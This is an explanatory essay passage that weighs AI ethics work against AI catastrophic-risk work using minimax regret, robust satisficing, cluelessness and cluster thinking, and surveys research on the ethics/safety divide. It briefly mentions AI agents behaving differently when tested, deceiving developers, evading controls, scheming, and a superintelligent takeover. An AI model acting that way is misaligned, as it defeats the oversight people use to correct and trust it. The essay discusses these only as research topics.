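Evidence twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move the range from 1–15% to about 2–26%, a large update that changes none of the answers. Single events are rarely informative enough to move either end of the range to 5%. To raise the bottom that far, she would need evidence about 5.2 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and to lower the top that far, she would need evidence about 3.4 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

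Narrowing the range can matter more than raising it. A range of 6–10% has the same midpoint as 1–15%, but it lies wholly above the break-even credence of 5%, so maximin and maximality now favour catastrophic-risk work. Evidence that rules out the low estimates is therefore a better reason to switch to that work than a new high estimate alone.

Minimax regret is the most sensitive of the four to ordinary updates, because in this example it gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as a credence. The midpoint of 1–15% is 8%, which is also above the 6.9% at which the researcher should switch if she has ten years left. In that case, after allowing for what she loses by moving, her worst regret is 4.6 lives if she stays and 3.4 if she moves.

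A funder can reduce its worst regret by splitting its money, even if returns don't diminish. With a probability range of 1–15%, the best split under minimax regret is 71% for catastrophic-risk work and 29% for near-term work. This lowers the worst regret from 0.32 lives to 0.23 per year of work funded. If the range moves to 2–26%, the share for catastrophic-risk work rises to 87%, a shift of about a sixth of the budget, although the same evidence doesn't change the researcher's choice of work.

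### What climate planners do

Planners have used these ideas for water supplies, energy, coastal flooding and climate policy. Researchers at the research organisation RAND developed one family of methods, *robust decision making*, around 2000. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, compare how each plan performs and look for the conditions in which a plan fails.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The versions differ in their assumptions about economic growth, the climate, and those costs and damages. The team worked out the best emissions path for each version, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 versions to find the path with the smallest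 worst regret.

That path ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When the team instead gave every version equal probability and maximized the average result, the best policy reached net zero nearly thirty years later. The dates differ because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much led to four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as great. The 2050 date doesn't depend only on the very worst case, since the path with the lowest average regret also reaches net zero that year.

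The researcher has no comparable model of AI catastrophe, but she can go through similar steps by hand. She can list her options, vary the assumptions that matter most and look for combinations that would make each option a mistake. Moving to AI safety would be a mistake if the risk is low, if her project does little to reduce it, or if she turns out to be bad at the work and can't get her old job back. A leave of absence would protect her against the last of these. A funder can similarly pay a large grant in stages, so it can stop if the project isn't working.

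The climate result itself doesn't carry over. Near-term work has the larger worst regret in the example only because 15% is further from the break-even credence than 1% is. Minimax regret also depends heavily on which assumptions a person includes. Suppose the researcher accepts that catastrophic-risk work might remove ten times as much risk as she assumed, or only a tenth as much. At a 15% risk it could then save 12 lives a year, so near-term work has a worst regret of 11.6. The worst regret for catastrophic-risk work is still about 0.4. Under minimax regret, she should now choose catastrophic-risk work even if the top of her range is only 2%. Using the rule to avoid relying on a fragile probability has made her choice depend on another fragile number, the most optimistic guess about what safety work can achieve.

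### Is "good enough" a sound rule?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine the philosophical case for robust satisficing and raise two difficulties.

The rule requires a way to measure how much of the range an option covers. Counting each percentage point equally resembles giving every figure from 1% to 15% the same probability of being right. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that someone who assigns such probabilities has a single credence after all, which here is the average, 8%, and could simply maximize expected value.

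Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. When the evidence is poor, the right response may be to hold the whole set of probabilities, rather than to treat them as rival candidates for one correct figure. Measuring part of the set isn't the same as assigning a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this answer is, because practitioners often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that there is a correct one to find.

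Even if the answer works, the researcher still has to choose how to measure the range. Catastrophic-risk work is the better option across 71% of it if she counts percentage points, but only 41% if she counts ratios, which make the step from 1% to 2% as big as the step from 5% to 10%. Estimates of AI risk differ by factors of ten or more, so ratios are at least as natural a choice as percentage points.

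The researcher also needs a reason to look for an option that is good enough across most of the range, rather than one that is best across most of it. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each probability is a voter. If voters can name only a favourite, similar candidates split the vote. Suppose three safety projects are almost equally good, and each is slightly the best across a third of the range above 5%. Each gets 24% of the votes. Near-term work gets 29% and wins, although 71% of the voters prefer any of the safety projects to it. If voters can approve every option that is good enough, the safety projects don't take votes from one another.

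This works only if the acceptable level is fixed in advance. But practitioners usually define "good enough" as low regret, and regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone offers the researcher a third project that would save one life a year if the risk is 1%, falling steadily to none if it is 15%. The worst regret is now 0.8 for near-term work, 0.92 for catastrophic-risk work and 1.2 for the new project. Under minimax regret, the offer means she should switch from catastrophic-risk work to near-term work, even though she won't take the new project.

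Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed level, though they draw no firm conclusion about the rule as a whole and think another voting method might be better. They note that nobody can check the rule's record on long-term policy yet, because the long-term results aren't in. With a fixed level, the result depends heavily on where the researcher sets it. Any level between 0.08 and 0.4 lives favours near-term work, and any level between 0.4 and 1.2 favours catastrophic-risk work. She needs a reason for her choice that doesn't depend on which job she already wants, such as what similar researchers usually achieve in a year.

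### Not knowing whether the work helps

The range from 1% to 15% covers uncertainty about how likely a catastrophe is. A deeper worry is *cluelessness*, the inability to say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. In a simple case, stopping to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. Those children's actions have effects for thousands of years, and Greaves argues that we have no reason to expect the effects to fade or cancel out. But we also have no reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad, so they don't change the act's expected value, and simple cluelessness is no obstacle to deciding whether to help.

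In complex cases, there are real reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but the reasons are not symmetrical and nobody knows how to add up the effects. Safety research may make AI easier to control, but it may also speed up AI's development. Work against AI fraud may train the regulators who later deal with greater dangers, or it may make people trust AI too much.

Mogensen combines this problem with maximality to argue that someone who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The malaria charity can save a young child's life for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends an average of $7,500 on a treat for one seriously ill child. But saving lives may raise or lower the future population, either of which might be good or bad, and privately funded bed nets may also affect local politics. If the range of reasonable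 probabilities is wide enough to reflect these uncertainties, neither charity is better at every probability in that range, so maximality permits giving to either.

The same reasoning could make an update about AI risk irrelevant. Suppose the researcher thinks the long-run side effects of either kind of work could range from ten lives lost a year to ten saved. Catastrophic-risk work saves 0.8 lives at a 10% risk and 4 at a 50% risk. Both figures are small compared with that uncertainty, so under maximality she could choose either kind of work at either estimate.

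Critics reply that, by the same argument, a well-meaning donor might as well support a charity that *spreads* malaria, so one of the assumptions must be wrong, most likely the very wide range of probabilities. Other critics have argued more recently that Mogensen understates the problem because he leaves out some of the things people are most clueless about. Mogensen says only that people who rank causes should face the challenge, not that it is unanswerable.

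The first reply is a good reason to doubt Mogensen's conclusion, but it doesn't identify the mistake. Cluelessness is also a poor argument for staying in near-term work, since that work has unpredictable long-run effects too. Cluelessness most weakens arguments that rely on the distant future. If the researcher counts only people alive today, fewer unknown effects matter, so cluelessness weakens the comparison between 0.4 and 8*p* less.

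### Does every choice imply a probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider forecasts of extinction by AI too unreliable to guide policy, so they would object to the range as well as the single number. Their essay for AI as Normal Technology gives several reasons why the published figures may be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high estimate is a sign of commitment. A common scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to choose a figure at the high end of their range. Once a median has been published, later forecasters may stay close to it.

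More data wouldn't necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, an approach close to robust satisficing. One reader fairly replied that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. A policy that helps a little at every level of risk could still be a bad choice if the risk is 15% and a different policy would remove much of that risk.

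A common answer to their scepticism is that nobody can avoid using a probability, since anyone who stays in near-term work acts as though the risk is below 5%. If so, the researcher's task is easier, because she only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 5%, not whether it is 7% or 12%.

But her choice shows how likely she thinks the risk is only if she is maximizing expected value and accepts the other figures. She might believe the risk is 10% and stay because she doubts her safety work would achieve anything, or because she thinks discrimination is unjust whatever else is happening. A single choice also can't show that one credence guides all her decisions.

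Suppose she follows maximin, with a range of 1–15%, and judges each option by the good her own work does. She chooses near-term work over catastrophic-risk work, as though the risk were below 5%. She then chooses separately between a project that saves 0.9 lives immediately and one that saves a whole life later if there is no catastrophe. At a 15% risk the slower project would save only 0.85 lives on average, so she takes the immediate one. Here she acts as though the risk were above 10%, so no single probability explains both choices.

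Defenders of probabilities can reply that this inconsistency leads her to a worse choice. If the right figure is below 10%, she should have chosen the slower project, and if it is above 5%, she should have chosen catastrophic-risk work. At least one of these conditions must hold, so at least one of her choices did less good in expectation than the alternative. This is a serious problem for a foundation, which makes many such decisions. It matters less to a person making one career choice, who may reasonably care more about avoiding a bad result than about being consistent across choices she will never face.

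None of this makes the published estimates more reliable. Even if every choice implies a probability, that probability may be a poor estimate, and averaging a few dozen guesses doesn't produce a measurement.

### Limiting the weight of one number

Someone who finds these rules too formal can use *cluster thinking*, which Holden Karnofsky describes in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, considers what each implies and gives less weight to the less reliable ones. Karnofsky contrasts this with *sequence thinking*, in which a person breaks the question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever follows. The formula for the break-even credence is an example of sequence thinking.

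Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then lowers the estimates to account for uncertainty. In his example, Karnofsky halves the vaccination estimate twice and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% again, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but chooses the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable estimate, is a better organisation and has more expert support, and because similar charities have a better record.

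Cluster thinking limits the weight an uncertain argument can have. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than one that says it is ten times better. Karnofsky's main reason is that a single missing or mistaken step can badly distort a long calculation. He compares this to being drunk and thinking of a clever reason to jump from a height. A person who knows their judgement is impaired should refuse to act on the argument, however large the promised benefit.

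At an estimate of 10%, the researcher's expected-value calculation favours catastrophic-risk work by two to one. She can consider this result alongside what employers in AI safety think of her test project, how people with similar backgrounds have fared after moving, and what well-informed people outside both fields would advise. If these also favour moving, she has a strong case even though her 10% estimate is fragile. If they all favour staying, raising the estimate to 20% shouldn't change her mind. Better evidence for the original 10% might, because she could then give the calculation more weight.

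Cluster thinking is biased towards the normal. Karnofsky thinks unusual conclusions need firmer support, which protects people from fads but also makes them slow to respond to something new. He says he at first resisted arguments about global catastrophic risks that he later considered extremely important. He also thinks sequence thinking is better for understanding radically unfamiliar situations, and advanced AI may be one. He therefore uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make most final decisions.

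Cluster thinking is also harder to check. Karnofsky admits that he often can't explain exactly how he weighs the perspectives, and someone who wants to keep her job can easily convince herself that the perspectives in favour of staying deserve the most weight. The researcher can guard against this by writing down her perspectives and their weights before she reads the next forecast, and asking a colleague who made the opposite choice to review them.

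## Looking for work that serves both aims

Some projects might reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, which would make the researcher's choice between two specialised kinds of work less stark. Suppose she audits an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Only comparing how often it recommends men and women would do little about catastrophic risk. But if she also finds a way to tell whether the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, other researchers could use her method on far more dangerous systems.

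### A third option

Suppose a year of this combined work saves 0.25 + 5*p* lives at a credence of *p* (illustrative, like the other payoffs). It then does 62.5% as much good as near-term work does against present harms and as catastrophic-risk work does against catastrophe. At a credence of 5%, it saves 0.5 lives, while either specialised option saves 0.4. It saves the most lives of the three at any credence between 3% and 8.3%.

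The combined work also suits someone who can only estimate the risk as a range. If the risk is between 1% and 15%, the worst regret for the combined work is 0.20 lives a year, compared with 0.32 for catastrophic-risk work and 0.8 for near-term work.

These advantages disappear quickly if the project is less effective than she hoped:

| Loss of effectiveness | Lives saved in a year | Best choice when the credence is | Worst regret |
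|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 + 5*p* | 3% to 8.3% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.225 + 4.5*p* | 3.9% to 6.4% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.2 + 4*p* | Never (all three tie at 5%) | 0.40 |

A project that serves both aims can beat both specialised options only if its two percentages add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 125%, which leaves little room for error. A 20% loss would bring the total down to 100%, and the combined project would then do exactly as much good as half a year of each specialised kind.

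At a credence of 10%, the combined work saves 0.75 lives a year and catastrophic-risk work saves 0.8, so a graduate who would lose no time or productivity by specialising in catastrophic-risk work should do so. But the researcher would lose a year and a fifth of her productivity by moving fully to that work. If she can start the combined project without retraining, she saves 7.5 lives over ten years, compared with 5.76 if she moves and 4 if she stays in her current work. Her credence would have to be about 33% before a full move was better. If she would lose six months and a tenth of her productivity by starting the combined project, that threshold is about 14%.

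### Which projects might qualify

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study. They classified the titles and abstracts of 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and labs. Both groups work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, auditing, malicious use and weak regulation.

Work on a topic that AI ethics and AI safety share doesn't always serve both aims. In AI ethics, transparency often means giving people explanations they can act on, such as telling a rejected loan applicant to pay off a credit card. Safety researchers more often want to understand and control what happens inside the model, and that kind of explanation won't reveal whether a model is deceiving its developers.

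Audits look more promising. Roytburg and Miller suggest using mechanistic interpretability to audit algorithms for bias. They also propose a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to get around its safeguards and treating different groups fairly. Rules that make auditors independent of the companies they examine could help with either kind of harm.

The same is true of incident reporting. If companies must report discrimination and data leaks, they can use the same system to report an AI agent that evades its controls, provided the regulator has staff who can investigate both. Among papers that seriously connect the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers discuss this sort of public oversight, but only one of the 21 ethics papers does. These numbers are small, but an ethics researcher who took up the topic might have little competition.

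Security work can also serve both aims. Better defences against AI-assisted hacking protect a hospital's patient records today and might prevent a much larger attack on a power grid later.

Combining aims can make the work harder, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to make a model both private and robust to attack than to achieve either alone. Safeguards can also cause present harms. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. For a project with such harms, the 0.25 in the example could be negative.

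### How rarely the two fields work together

Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that most collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

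They call the links between the fields fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths across the divide. But when field labels were assigned to authors at random, the figure was still 86%. Nearly all of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. It would exist without any divide. The evidence that the fields are separate is better than the evidence that their links are unusually fragile.

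Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the papers and score how seriously each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the divide. Of the rest, 72 placed concerns from both fields side by side, 32 attacked the other field, and 59 engaged with the other field and combined its work with their own. Those 59 are 1.7% of the papers, while 9.5% of Roytburg and Miller's papers used terms from both fields. The samples differ, but shared vocabulary seems much more common than joint work.

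The scores are rough. When the researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest. Agreement became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings.

About three in ten of the 59 joint papers deal with moral questions, such as whose values an AI system should follow, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. But none of the 59 deals with making models robust to attack, a topic that a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. People may have missed good opportunities for technical work that serves both aims, or such work may be hard to do well, and the counts can't show which. The counts also measure only what papers discuss, and a security paper that never mentions ethics may still protect people from fraud.

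To find out what a narrow definition of safety leaves out, Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They counted a paper as safety research only if it dealt with dangers such as misuse, misalignment and loss of control in highly capable systems. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities.

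Part of this result follows from the definition, which usually puts bias in language models under ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore also checked how 254 papers about race describe the harm, regardless of field, and only three use the language of safety. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. Most companies' frameworks have thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but none for discrimination, so when a team audits for both safety and discrimination, the company may have to respond only to the safety findings.

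Even a narrow definition of AI safety can include much work that isn't about catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers are mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. The share across all safety research is probably higher, since much of it never reaches these conferences. Still, a funder can't assume that a project reduces catastrophic risk just because its authors call it AI safety.

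### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many people who work on present harms think that talk of catastrophe takes attention, money and talent away from them. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replies that people can care about both, and that regulators have to deal with both anyway. He accepts that resources are limited, but sees this as another reason for a joint approach, which would avoid inefficient specialisation. In the example, a combined project is more efficient than specialising only if it loses less than 20% of its effectiveness.

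Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, some read about its immediate harms, some read about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

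The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, though, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop, so the result may well have been chance.

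This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, treats the distraction claim as simply untrue, which goes too far because public concern isn't the same as money or staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' priorities.

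Silva and Oduro's counts partly test whether safety research has crowded out ethics research. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Crowding out should have reduced the share of ethics papers, but that share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition, and the counts don't show what safety researchers would otherwise have worked on.

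Catastrophic-risk work may draw its donors and researchers away from near-term work or attract new ones. Finding out which would require following grants and careers over several years.

Attention to present harms may also help reduce catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, whereas people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. It reports that message tests on 1,063 people support this. A campaign about present harms could therefore win support for independent audits that also detect greater dangers. But it could also lead to a law on chatbots for teenagers that does nothing to prevent catastrophe.

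### Could present harms lead to catastrophe?

If present harms make a catastrophe more likely, ordinary near-term work already serves both aims. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways this could happen. An *existential risk factor* is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers.

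In one pathway that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, the algorithms that select social media posts spread misinformation, people stop trusting their governments, and fewer of them cooperate when a deadly pandemic arrives. In another, countries race to build better AI, which raises the risk of nuclear war and tempts developers to skip safety precautions. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much any of these effects adds to the risk.

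Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms from AI could build up to a catastrophe. In a *decisive* catastrophe, one event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, hacking, surveillance, job losses and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy with unrest at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

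One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a shock to spread, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody could recover, since most economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms would combine. The idea so far rests on a plausible story, and Kasirzadeh accepts that it needs testing with simulations and better monitoring.

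The researcher can still work out how much the idea would affect her choice. If a year of near-term work removes a tenth as much catastrophic risk as a year of catastrophic-risk work, it saves 0.4 + 0.8*p* lives, and her break-even credence rises from 5% to 5.6%. At 10%, she should still prefer catastrophic-risk work, ignoring what she would lose by moving. The two would be equal at 10% if near-term work removed half as much catastrophic risk as catastrophic-risk work does.

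Audits of hiring software seem unlikely to serve both aims. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications, and discrimination in hiring is less likely to lead to a collapse than attacks on power grids. Work on misinformation or the concentration of power is more likely to serve both. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put these two among the five most severe AI risks of the next five years, although their threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the researcher's.

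If half of her 10% comes from slow, accumulative collapses that a technical safety project can't prevent, the project addresses only a 5% risk, and a year of work on it saves 0.4 lives, no more than near-term work does. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive catastrophes call for central control over the most advanced AI, while accumulative ones call for many separate bodies watching for trouble in their own sectors. Auditing hiring software is much closer to monitoring a sector than to central control.

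### Dual-purpose in name only

Calling a project dual-purpose is an easy way to avoid a hard choice. The researcher could keep auditing hiring software exactly as before, add a paragraph about catastrophic risk to her grant applications, and feel that she had responded to her new estimate. The fast growth in funding for catastrophic-risk work makes this more tempting. A safety team can do the same by mentioning fairness in a report and changing nothing else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may use the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover".

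A project that really serves both aims should differ from a project designed for only one. The researcher should be able to name the present harm and the catastrophe, explain how the project would reduce each, and say what she would do differently if she cared about only one of them. If she would plan the same project without the catastrophic risk, any effect on that risk is a side benefit, and probably a small one.

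She can also ask an expert in each field, separately, how much good the project would do compared with a typical project in that field. If they say 70% and 60%, the total is above 100%, and the project is worth considering at credences near her break-even point. If the near-term expert says 90% and the other says 5%, the total is below 100%, and one of the specialised options is better at every credence. The project may still be good near-term work, but her higher estimate of catastrophic risk gives her little reason to choose it.
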